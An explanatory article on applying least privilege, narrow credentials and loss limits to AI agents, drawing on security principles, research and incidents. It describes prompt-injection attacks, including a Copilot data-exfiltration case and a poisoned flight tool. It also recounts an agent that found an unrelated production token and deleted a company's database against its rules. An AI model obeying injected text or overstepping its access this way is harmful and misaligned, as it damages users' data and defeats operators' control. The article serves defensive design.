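# Least privilege, scoped credentials and spending caps for AI agents

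## What is least privilege, and why is it hard to apply to an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and using tools, such as a web browser, a command line, a payment service or somebody's mailbox. The model calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to call next, until it judges the task done. Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. The principle is much older than agents, but it suits them because an agent can do no more than its tools and credentials allow. Restricting those tools and credentials limits the damage it can do, without anyone having to predict the model's actions.

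Suppose a woman asks the assistant on her laptop what time she meets her accountant on Thursday. The assistant's operator (the person or organisation that deploys an agent and decides what it may reach) has connected it to her calendar, mail and file storage. Each connection runs through a tool connector, software that exposes a service's operations to the agent as callable tools. Many connectors follow a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The model selects the calendar search tool and fills in the date. The connector sends the request to the calendar service with a credential, a secret or token that lets its holder act on a system. The service checks what the credential allows and returns Thursday's entries, and the model answers "half past two".

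That answer required one permission, to read one calendar. A permission allows one operation on one resource. But suppose she clicked through a single consent screen when she set up the assistant. Her click was a grant, a decision to give the agent permissions. The scope of the resulting credential, meaning the set of permissions it carries, also includes sending mail and deleting files. The model had both of these permissions while it worked on the question about Thursday, though it needed neither. The agent's effective authority is everything it can cause to happen, including through credentials it finds while working and tools that have their own credentials, so it may be broader than that scope. For example, an old email containing a password adds to the assistant's effective authority even though nobody granted it that password.

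### Two principles from 1975

The standard statement of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists it among eight design principles. It holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reproduced in Levchenko, 2017, *Principles*). The main reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces interactions among privileged programs, which makes unintended uses of privilege less likely, and leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. None of this depends on anyone's motives, so an operator can limit an agent without first establishing what the model was "trying" to do, which would take a long time.

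The companion principle is fail-safe defaults, which Saltzer and Schroeder credited to E. Glaser (1965): "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." A program starts with no access, and the protection scheme lists the conditions under which it gets some. According to the page that Levchenko reproduces, a mistake in a list of permissions tends to refuse something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to come in and insiders may use only in an emergency.

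The assistant's operator learns about a missing permission much sooner than an unnecessary one. If the operator forgets to connect the calendar, the woman gets no answer and complains the same afternoon. But if the assistant is mistakenly left able to delete files, she still gets correct answers for months, and nobody notices the mistake until something deletes her files.

A few of the other principles also matter for agents. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, which for an agent would mean a check on every tool call. Separation of privilege means using two keys instead of one, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. A rule that a person must approve each payment an agent proposes is a version of this. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) restates psychological acceptability as the requirement that security should not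 make a system significantly harder to use.

### Access lists, capabilities and ambient authority

A system can store permissions with the resource or with the holder. An access-control list is stored with the resource, and Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary describes it as a list of the principals (user accounts, for instance) that may access that resource. A capability is stored with the holder. The glossary defines it as "an unforgeable ticket" that names an object and proves that whoever presents it may use that object.

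On paper the two look like the same information. Draw a table with a row for each party and a column for each resource, and for the woman with the accountant it might come out like this:

| | Calendar | Mailbox | File storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The woman | read, change | read, send | read, change, delete |
| A colleague | read | none | read |
| The assistant | read | none | none |

Each column of an access matrix is an access-control list, and each row is a set of capabilities. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, argue that this resemblance is misleading, for reasons that bear quite directly on agents. One reason is that, under an access-control list, a program refers to a resource by something like a file name, which anybody can type, and the system separately checks whether the program may access it. A capability both identifies a resource and grants access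 to it, so a program without a capability for a file cannot even refer to it.

Their other reason is that running programs come and go too fast for administrators to keep lists of them. In practice, access-control lists name user accounts, and a program gets all the permissions of the account that started it. In 2003 Miller and colleagues knew of no access-control-list system that treated individual running processes as separate parties. Capability systems did treat them separately, so a user could start a program with only the part of her authority that it needed. An assistant that logs in as its user gets everything the user's account has. In the table, this removes the bottom row and gives the assistant the permissions in the top row, including deletion.

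Ambient authority is permission that applies to whatever a program does because of the user it runs as, without the program presenting it for the particular request. Miller and colleagues compare it to a world without keys, where a door opens when the right person walks up to it. In Unix, for example, a program asks to open a file without presenting a credential, and the system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under. This is convenient and does little harm when a program serves one party, but it causes problems when a program acts for several.

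### The confused deputy

The problem got its name in 1988 from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. Hardy and his colleagues later had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in SYSX generally. The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file called (SYSX)BILL.

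Then a user who had learned that name gave it as the file for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system checked the compiler's license, which allowed the write, and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records. Hardy does not say whether the user meant any harm, but the mechanism is the same either way.

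The obvious repairs work badly. The compiler could not reject file names in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It could not reject SYSX either, because the directory did not exist when the programmers wrote that code, and somebody might have legitimate access to a file in it. Checking only for the billing file would have left the other sensitive files open. In Hardy's diagnosis, the output code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the compiler received its license. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the license, and had no way to keep them apart. Tymshare added a system call that let a program declare which authority it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two.

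Hardy's remedy was capabilities. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file and nothing else in SYSX, and the user would give it another for the output file. A user without access to the billing records would have no capability for them to give the compiler, so the accident could not happen. Hardy had an interest in this remedy, since he was senior architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system rests on capabilities. He also admits to changing details of the story, but readers can check the argument without trusting the anecdote. A confused deputy is any program led to use its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

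### Agents as confused deputies

An agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write, and it may treat some of that text as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) lists emails, calendar events, web pages and desktop notifications as carriers, so even answering the question about Thursday exposes the assistant to it. Anyone who can send the woman a calendar invitation could include an instruction to forward her latest bank statement. The assistant could follow it because it has access to her mailbox, even though the sender does not.

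A vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software, followed this pattern. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how an attacker sent the victim a message with a hidden prompt. When the victim asked Copilot to, say, summarise the message, the prompt made Copilot search for sensitive information such as other emails, encode what it found and hide it in a harmless-looking link. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker. Copilot needed to read only the message to summarise it, so the search through other data violated least privilege, which the paper lists among the principles the attack broke.

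Copilot's case is harder than that of Hardy's compiler because an agent's purposes come partly from the text it reads. The compiler's programmers knew which write was for the statistics and which was for the user, and only lacked a way to tell the operating system. An operator could give an agent a separate capability for each resource, with no ambient authority, and an injected paragraph could still persuade it to use the one for the mailbox. Capabilities keep the sender of that paragraph from reaching anything the agent has no capability for, but the only protection they offer for what it can reach is that the operator can grant fewer of them.

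Researchers are trying to build models that ignore instructions in the material they read, but the results so far are best-effort, and attackers have found ways round them. Complete success may also be unwelcome. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents learn to use a tool by reading its documentation, and that a user who asks for a summary of one bug report may be glad when the agent notices a link to another and reads that too. An attack differs from these cases in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, and software can't easily judge either. Even a model that followed no instructions in its data would still have to use the data, so whoever wrote the data would influence what the model does next.

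### Three sources of the same harm

An agent can do damage without an attacker, simply by misjudging what a user wants. Zhang and colleagues note that people give agents ambiguous requests in ordinary language, and that a wrong reading can disclose information nobody meant to disclose. "Clear my Thursday", for example, might mean declining the meetings, moving them or deleting them.

Injected instructions are another source, as with Copilot. The tool itself can also be at fault. Zhang and colleagues describe a hypothetical travel agent that queries a compromised flight-search tool while planning five days in Paris. The tool's reply tells the agent to authorise a $500 payment to the attacker's account. The attack can also be in the tool's description. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss descriptions whose "canonical examples" of use lead the agent to fill in the wrong arguments, although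 nothing in them looks like a command. A tool may also be broken. A connector whose "archive" operation actually deletes would do the same damage without an attacker.

Most defences address only one of these problems. A detector for injected text has nothing to detect when the model merely misreads its user, and improving the model's judgement does not fix a broken connector. A credential without permission to delete files blocks the deletion in every case, provided that the request has to go through that credential. This condition matters most for tools, because a hostile connector with its own broad credential can act without going through the agent. The operator therefore has to narrow the connector's access too.

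Such a limit also differs from training, which only makes a bad action less likely. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a guard that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, and observe that an attacker can target the remaining 1%. A service that checks scopes refuses an out-of-scope request every time, whoever or whatever prompted it.

### Why nobody can write the list in advance

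An operator can list the permissions an ordinary program needs, but this is harder for an agent. Android, for example, offers developers a fixed set of permissions. An app's developer knows what the app is for and selects from them, the user sees the selection at installation, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the app needs what it asks for. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that none of this carries over to an agent. A language model can behave like almost any program depending on what somebody asks of it, so there is no specific app to examine and no developer who knows its purpose. The right permissions have to be predicted from a sentence in ordinary language, written by a user who may know nothing about security.

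Their example is a browser agent given the task "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". GitLab is a site where programmers keep code and discuss problems with it. Under least privilege, the agent could open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but it could not access anything else on GitLab or in the user's browser session. Nobody could have written a policy this specific before the task arrived.

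Now the user adds, "summarize issue 745 for me". The agent needs to read the discussion and no longer needs to write, so its permissions should change. Wiping the agent's working memory and predicting a new policy from the new request is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned. The alternative is to adjust the policy while the agent carries on, but by then its memory contains text from the issue page, which a stranger may have written. Suppose issue 745 depends on issue 612. A good summary would cover both, so the agent has a legitimate reason to ask for more access. An injected instruction would also appear as text on the page that makes wider access look necessary. Adjusting the policy seems difficult mainly because the evidence about what the agent needs comes from the same places as the attacks.

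Zhang and colleagues reach a similar view by looking at how an agent plans. Its plans change with new facts and clarifications, so fixed, handwritten policies soon stop fitting them. If a policy is too tight, the task fails halfway, and if it is loose enough to cover every turn the task might take, it barely limits the agent.

The contrast with older software is not quite so sharp, though. Web browsers have long run code that their makers never saw, a parallel that Christodorescu and colleagues also draw. Browsers isolate each page's scripts and apply rules based on the address a script came from. An agent has no equally reliable way to tell where an instruction came from, and its isolation is either missing or not guaranteed. Many agents also have only one job. An agent that copies invoice totals into a spreadsheet has needs almost as fixed as an app's, and its operator can list them quickly.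 The problem grows as agents become more general, so it is worst for all-purpose assistants that have access to someone's mail, files and calendar.

Christodorescu and colleagues report that agents currently tend to have uniform access to all their tools, whether or not the task requires them. They quote OpenAI's documentation, "Enable only the connectors needed for the current task", and describe this as least privilege that the user enforces by hand. For the woman with the accountant, that means disconnecting her mail and files before she asks about Thursday, then reconnecting them ten minutes later when she wants the assistant to find the invoice and send it.

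## How does the breadth of a grant set the worst case?

Suppose the woman disconnects her mail and files before she asks about Thursday. The model is about as likely as before to misread her question, or to follow an instruction someone put in a calendar entry, but it can no longer delete her files when that happens. A narrower grant reduces the damage from a bad action even if it doesn't make one less likely.

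Banks make the same separation when they estimate the expected loss on a loan. They multiply the probability that the borrower defaults by the share of the debt they would then fail to recover and by the amount outstanding. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) adapt this formula to agents. They define expected harm as the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its "blast radius", which is roughly how much the action can affect. Nagaraj and Lee work in the Federal Reserve system, but the paper is preliminary, presents their own views and uses illustrative numbers.

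An operator who buys a model from a vendor has limited control over the probability of a failure. The grant has much more influence on the severity and the blast radius. For example, an agent that can only read a contract may leak it, but cannot sign or delete it.

### An invented example

In an example with invented figures, a company's agent misjudges 1 in 100,000 refund requests. Over 1,000,000 requests, the company should expect 10 misjudgements. If the agent's credential allows refunds of at most 200 dollars, and each misjudgement costs that much, the expected loss is 2,000 dollars. If the credential instead gives access to the company's main payment account and each misjudgement costs 500,000 dollars, the expected loss is 5 million dollars.

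| Over 1,000,000 tasks | Narrow grant | Broad grant |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per misjudgement | 200 dollars | 500,000 dollars |
| Expected misjudgements | 10 | 10 |
| Expected loss | 2,000 dollars | 5 million dollars |
| Expected loss with a model that errs half as often | 1,000 dollars | 2.5 million dollars |

A better model helps under both grants. But to cut the broad grant's expected loss to 2,000 dollars by improving the model alone, the company would need 2,500 times fewer misjudgements, or one in 250 million tasks. A single misjudgement would still cost half a million dollars, which might be enough to close a small company.

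The company can also calculate the chance of at least one misjudgement. If p is the probability of a misjudgement in one task, all N tasks go well with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one misjudgement is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With these numbers, it is about 1% after 1,000 tasks, 63% after 100,000 and 99.995% after 1,000,000. At that scale, the company should assume a misjudgement will happen and estimate the resulting loss.

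The formula assumes that p is the same for every task and that tasks fail independently of each other. Real tasks often share a cause of failure, such as a misleading line in a manual that the agent consults every time. Take an extreme case, in which the million tasks come in 1,000 batches of 1,000 and every task in a batch succeeds or fails together. The expected number of misjudgements is still 10. But the chance of seeing any falls to about 1%, and in that 1% the company gets 1,000 at once, which under the broad grant would cost 500 million dollars. (Separate agents that share a model can fail together in the same way.)

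The assumption also fails because attackers choose their targets. Someone who finds an injected instruction that works will use it again, probably against the agents with the most valuable access. So a narrow grant may well reduce both the probability of an attack and the damage it does, although the argument for narrowing does not depend on the lower probability.

### Why good test results say little about rare losses

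Suppose the company tests its agent on 1,000 tasks before deploying it. If the agent's true misjudgement rate is 1 in 100,000, it has a 99% chance of making no misjudgements in the test. A far worse agent could also pass, because at the usual 95% confidence level, 1,000 tests without a misjudgement rule out only rates above about 3 in 1,000. A rate just under that would produce nearly 3,000 misjudgements in a million tasks. To support a claim of 1 in 100,000 at the same confidence level, the company would need about 300,000 tests without a misjudgement.

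An average score also ignores how much harm each failure does. Two agents that each succeed on 99.9% of tasks get the same score, even if one fails by wording an email badly and the other by emptying an account.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) presents a method for forecasting rare failures from small tests, since nobody could test billions of queries directly. Each query has its own probability of producing a bad output. Most of these probabilities are tiny but a few are much larger, so the highest one an operator encounters tends to rise as the number of queries grows. The method estimates the probabilities for a test set and extrapolates the pattern among the largest ones to a bigger deployment.

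*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calculates the chance that at least one of n queries has a risk above some threshold as one minus the chance that all n stay below it. The paper reports that this worked in a test on 7,725 prompts (25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests), where a random 30% were used to forecast the rest. If paraphrases of the same request ended up on both sides of the split, the test was easier than a real deployment would be.

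Such forecasts are useful, but they need future queries to resemble past ones, as *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* acknowledges. An attacker or a newly connected tool can suddenly change the queries. The forecasts also estimate only how often something goes wrong. The possible damage depends on the grant, and an operator can often determine it by reading what the credential allows.

### What makes up the worst case

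Worst-case loss is the largest loss that an agent's effective authority permits, regardless of the model's goals. It depends on what the agent can reach, what it can do there, how fast it can act, how long it can continue before somebody stops it, and how much the operator can recover afterwards. Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, lists similar factors in its guidance on agents: the scope of an agent's actions, whether they are reversible, and how autonomous the agent is. It suggests that organisations limit agents' access to tools and external systems at the planning stage.

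A credential's scope most directly describes its reach and the actions it permits. But the size of an action can be a poor guide to the size of the loss, as options trading shows. Suppose an agent sells a call option for 300 dollars, which gives the buyer the right to buy 100 shares at 50 dollars each. The account does not hold those shares. If the price rises to 150 dollars, the account must buy the shares at 150 and sell them at 50, for a net loss of 9,700 dollars. The potential loss is unlimited because the share price can keep rising.

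*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined 26 options-trading systems built around language models and found that 13 could reach unbounded loss. A single tool call can be enough to open a position with that risk. Seventeen of the 26 could place trades without a mandatory human step. The broker TradeStation states that its connector never narrows the customer's account permissions, so an agent can make any kind of trade the customer is approved to make. Another system, Theta Desk, can also write uncovered options, but its language model can only veto trades and so cannot cause a loss by itself. These results describe what each system's documented order path allows, not losses anyone suffered.

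An agent's speed and running time multiply the loss from a single action. The 200-dollar limit on the refund agent protects against a single misjudgement, but if a fault made the agent repeat a 200-dollar refund every second through an eight-hour night, it would pay out 5.76 million dollars, more than eleven times what one misjudgement costs under the broad grant. A limit on each action therefore bounds the worst case only if something also limits the number of actions. Speed hardly matters for a deletion, because one request can do all the damage.

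Residual loss is what remains after refunds, restores and revocations. A bank may reverse a mistaken payment, and a deleted file may have a copy, but a leak can't be undone once a stranger has read the document. Recovery is also the hardest component for operators to judge in advance, because it often depends on how another company stores its data.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Railway, a cloud hosting company, ran the live production database that PocketOS's customers depended on. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that an agent deleted that database on 24 April 2026.

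The company's founder, Crane, gives the most detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote it a little over 30 hours after the deletion, while the data was still missing and he was furious with Railway. Railway published its own account a few days later, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, the storage that held the database, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

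The account of what led up to this relies on Crane's word. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, looked for a token that would let it do so, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service. The request went through without a confirmation step, and the deletion took nine seconds.

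Crane says the project's rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When he asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That fits the events, but a model generates such explanations afterwards, so they are weak evidence of what caused its actions. The rules did not prevent the deletion. Jarmak (2026) argues in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that blast radius depends on what an agent is able to do, and that a warning in its prompt removes none of those abilities.

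According to Crane, PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains, and nothing in Railway's process for creating it warned that it could also delete production volumes. Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account, the widest level Railway offers, and concedes that the process did not make it obvious which level to choose.

The backups seemed to have gone as well. Crane says Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. By February 2026 Railway had published a caveat that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, but a customer could easily miss one line in a list of limitations. PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories,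 calendars and confirmation emails. The payment system went on billing some newer customers who had no accounts in the restored database.

Railway later recovered the data, according to a message from Crane dated 27 April and reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab also writes that the customer has all its data again. He says that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters such as a data-centre failure. He does not say which copy Railway used. The remaining loss was about three days of disruption and a lot of manual work, far less than Crane feared when he wrote his post.

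PocketOS could not have counted on this. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had made the same API call on the wrong volume while trying to fix a database that would not start. The customer asked in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) whether any copy survived. A Railway employee answered that the call deletes a volume immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard. The thread ends without a recovery. The customer describes the mistake as their own and mentions no agent, so ordinary human error appears to have caused the same loss.

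Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (1 May 2026) announced that volume deletions through the API now wait 48 hours, as they already did in the dashboard. Abdelwahab adds that the backups get the same delay and that the company will review how customers choose a token.

### Which limit would have stopped it?

Delayed deletion is the safeguard most likely to have prevented the data loss. Crane says he alerted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have left plenty of time to undo the request. The database would still have gone offline, but for much less than a weekend. The delay would also have required no foresight from PocketOS, because it protects the volume even when nobody knows how much a token allows.

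Railway's delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. A deletion on a Friday afternoon becomes final on Sunday afternoon, which is perhaps too soon for an archive that nobody opens at weekends. The delay also covers only the operation that Railway attached it to. An agent with the database's own password could empty every table with ordinary database commands without deleting the volume, so the delay would not apply.

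Nagaraj and Lee prove that neither detection nor reversibility can substitute for prevention when a harm is irreversible. Their proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, which was true of Railway's API in April. By adding the delay, Railway stopped every token from immediately and permanently deleting a volume, including tokens that customers had forgotten about. This is prevention in Nagaraj and Lee's sense, but the service carried it out instead of the operator.

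Separate backups would have reduced the damage, though they would not have stopped the deletion. With a nightly copy stored elsewhere, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings plus the time needed to restore, provided the agent could not delete the copy too. Jarmak warns that a recovery procedure can pass its tests while depending on credentials whose compromise would also destroy the means of recovery. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* still says that wiping a volume deletes its backups, and recommends exporting the database on a schedule. Its example stores the exports in a bucket inside the customer's own Railway project. A token with access to the whole account could presumably delete that bucket too, so the guide's alternative of storing exports outside Railway would be safer.

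Keeping production credentials away from the agent would have prevented the deletion, since the agent would have had no token to find. But PocketOS did not know that the file contained a production credential, so a rule such as "keep production tokens off this machine" would have failed. Running the agent in an isolated environment that contains only the files for its task would have worked better, because it does not require anyone to know what each forgotten token can do.

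Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server, which leaves no token on the disk and gives the agent a fixed set of tools. His claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong. The PocketOS agent bypassed its intended access by finding a token and sending a request directly, and a fixed set of tools doesn't prevent an agent from doing the same with a token that is already on the disk.

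A narrower token is the most obvious remedy, and the hardest to assess. An August 2025 copy of Railway's *Public API Reference* already describes project tokens that work in only one environment of one project. Crane's claim that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource was therefore wrong about environments. A staging-only token should not have worked on production. But PocketOS wanted the token to manage its web domains, and if those domains belonged to its live service, the narrowest suitable token would have been one for production. Nothing in the documentation suggests that such a token would have allowed domain changes but refused deletions.

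Crane was right about operations. A token limited to changing domains would have stopped the deletion, whichever environment the token belonged to. Railway's *Public API* still lists token types for accounts, workspaces and environments, but none for a single operation. It also lists limits of 100 to 10,000 requests an hour, depending on the customer's plan, but these would not have prevented a deletion that took one request. Railway does offer finer choices to outside applications that ask a user for access. In April, by Abdelwahab's own account, the easiest route led to the broadest token. In its August 2026 guidance, Railway tells agents to choose the narrowest token that does the job.

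## Why do operators grant agents broad access?

For years before anyone deployed an agent, administrators gave ordinary software far more access than it used, despite advice to choose the narrowest token. Most of their reasons for doing so also apply to agents.

### Over-permission before agents

Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* drew on more than 500 risk assessments of cloud systems run by Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It counted both people and programs as "identities", and found that they used 1% of the permissions they had. More than half were "super admins" with access to everything, and over 60% had not used a single permission in the previous 90 days. Microsoft's follow-up, the *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report*, put the share of permissions used at 2%.

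Microsoft was selling a tool for trimming permissions, and the organisations it assessed may not be typical. The 1% figure also overstates the problem. The three clouds together offered over 40,000 permissions, so an account with all of them would have to use 400 to reach 1%. Some unused permissions are also needed, such as the one for restoring a backup, which may go unused for years. But even if the true figure were 10%, 90% of permissions would be surplus.

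*Permissions on the Loose* (2026) comes closer to measuring need. It covers 789 serverless applications, which are programs that a cloud company runs on demand, and uses a tool called PrivLess to infer the permissions each one requires. Developers had granted 538,390 permissions in total, but PrivLess found a need for only 1,896, or 0.35%. Only 47.7% of the applications had more permissions than they needed, and most of the excess came from wildcards, patterns such as "every operation on storage" that grant hundreds of permissions at once. Using a wildcard is much quicker for a developer than working out a list of the permissions needed. PrivLess could remove 98.69% of the permissions in applications with wildcards, compared with 61.78% in those without.

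Defaults also affect how much access operators grant. GitHub runs automated jobs called workflows for the projects it hosts, for instance to test each change to the code. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a 2022 finding that 99.8% of 447,000 of these workflows were over-privileged. At the time, a workflow's token could read and write to the repository unless somebody changed the setting, so the 99.8% mainly reflects how many developers kept the default. In February 2023, GitHub (2023) called that default "too permissive" and made read-only the default for new organisations, but left existing ones as they were. That June, GitHub (2023) reported that a significant number of workflows still had write access they did not require.

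### What studies of tool connectors have measured

Nobody seems to have compared granted and needed permissions across tool connectors in the same way. The large studies measure neighbouring things.

In *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) scanned the code of 2,562 MCP connectors for calls to sensitive functions. They found network calls in 1,438 connectors, system calls (such as starting another program) in 1,237 and file operations in 613. These counts don't show that connectors have more access than they need, because a connector that searches the web, for example, has to use the network. Li and colleagues are more concerned that connectors typically run on the user's machine with little or no isolation. A connector for searching documents could therefore read the keys its user logs in to servers with, even if its current code doesn't.

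The paper's table suggests that popular connectors are more dangerous, although the paper concludes that less popular ones tend to be. It measures popularity by the stars that GitHub users give to projects they like. The table's totals add up to exactly 2,562, so they seem to count connectors, although the paper describes them as counts of calls. On that reading, 45% of connectors with ten stars or fewer make system calls, compared with 43 of the 47 connectors (91%) with between 1,001 and 10,000 stars. Popular connectors may just do more, but an operator shouldn't take popularity as a sign of narrow access.

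Other researchers have looked at who can use a connector. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined 7,973 connectors that agents reach over the internet. About 30% used OAuth, the standard by which a user gives an application access to an account without handing over the password. Another 29% used a fixed token or key, and many of the others exposed their tools without authentication. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 internet-facing connectors and found no OAuth in 380 of them. In a wider pool of 640, it counted 687 tools that offered operating-system commands without requiring a credential.

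Missing authentication is a different fault from over-permission, though each makes the other worse. If a connector has a broad credential and does not check who is calling, a stranger can do everything that credential allows.

### Why the grants come out broad

The operator of a general-purpose agent does not know in advance which tasks it will be given. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a developer who links a coding agent to GitHub with an older type of token. The agent can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the developer can access. Summarising one repository's open issues requires only two read-only tools in that repository. A token limited to reading that repository would be enough, and would also have stopped a reported attack in which instructions planted in a public repository led an agent to publish private ones. But the developer might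 next ask the agent to fix a failing build, which requires writing, and then to work in another repository. An operator who wants to set the agent up only once will choose a token that covers all three tasks.

Operators sometimes grant broad access because the service offers nothing narrower. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 11 randomly chosen applications from Google's marketplace. One of them, Canvas, which students use to submit assignments, asks for full access to a user's Google Drive but was seen reading files only so that the student could pick one. (For closed-source applications, the study could observe only the user's side of the traffic, so it may have missed some uses.) Finer scopes would help Canvas but would not solve the whole problem. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope covers a type of operation, such as starting a transfer, but does not specify the payee or the amount,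 so it cannot distinguish the transfer a user asked for from any other.

Services that offer a choice of scopes may give developers little help in choosing. Google publishes the scopes that each operation in its 517 APIs accepts, and *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that when an operation accepts several, Google leaves the choice to the developer. The program works with either a broad scope or a narrow one, so testing will not reveal a poor choice.

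Developers also request every permission at installation so they don't have to ask again. Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use* gives this as the usual reason apps have more permissions than they need. In the 2022 figures it cites from the security company Permiso, vendors of tools that check clouds for unsafe settings used only 11% of the permissions their customers gave them. Those vendors know about least privilege, so ignorance can't fully explain the excess. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, adds that connectors request more scopes as they gain features and never give any up when features are removed. That is plausible, but the catalogue doesn't measure it.

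Access tends to last once granted. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) reports that the more common design is for a connector to obtain authorisation once, store it and reuse it for later calls. If the connector does not check which agent is calling, one agent can use access granted to another.

Many agents run under their user's account, which already exists and works. Giving an agent its own account means that somebody has to decide what it may do, which is hard when its needs are unknown. Michael Scott, head of security at the data access control company Immuta, says in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that excessive permissions are especially common among agents that use an employee's credentials. He adds that one agent may act for several employees with different permissions.

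Some operators grant broad access intending to narrow it later. In Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells software for containing breaches, says an agent gets wide access while people find out what it is good for, and then nobody wants to disrupt a workflow that has become useful. Companies plan to restrict access once they understand the agent, he says, "but that day rarely comes." This is his impression, and he doesn't give a count of how many pilot projects reach production with their original credentials.

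Operators put off restricting an agent's access because nobody notices an unused permission, such as a calendar assistant's ability to delete files, until something goes wrong. Parkinson and colleagues argue that excess permissions persist because the people who hold them never use most of them.

### Approval fatigue

An operator could instead give an agent very little access and have it ask for the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long worked this way by default, asking its user before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. It described "approval fatigue", in which people who approve prompts all day stop paying attention to what they are approving. By August the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

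If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment in the August post is better evidence. A research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid professional testers and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it ran nothing harmful.) Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with fatigue.

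The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also had something to promote, since the post announces an automated check that replaces most of the prompts and blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, real users would have to be several times more alert than these testers for the prompts to offer much protection.

Users also stop the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without asking. A few of these rules allow every command. Many more allow any use of an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks bypassed. So a user may begin with an agent that has to ask for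 everything, get tired of answering, and end up with one that asks for almost nothing. This is arguably worse than granting broad access from the start, because an operator who chose narrow access may still believe it is narrow.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but 3% of its individual permission requests. Plans come up far less often and describe the work in terms the user cares about. Perhaps operators should ask people fewer, broader questions, although approving a plan does not by itself prevent the agent from departing from it.

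### What companies report about their agents

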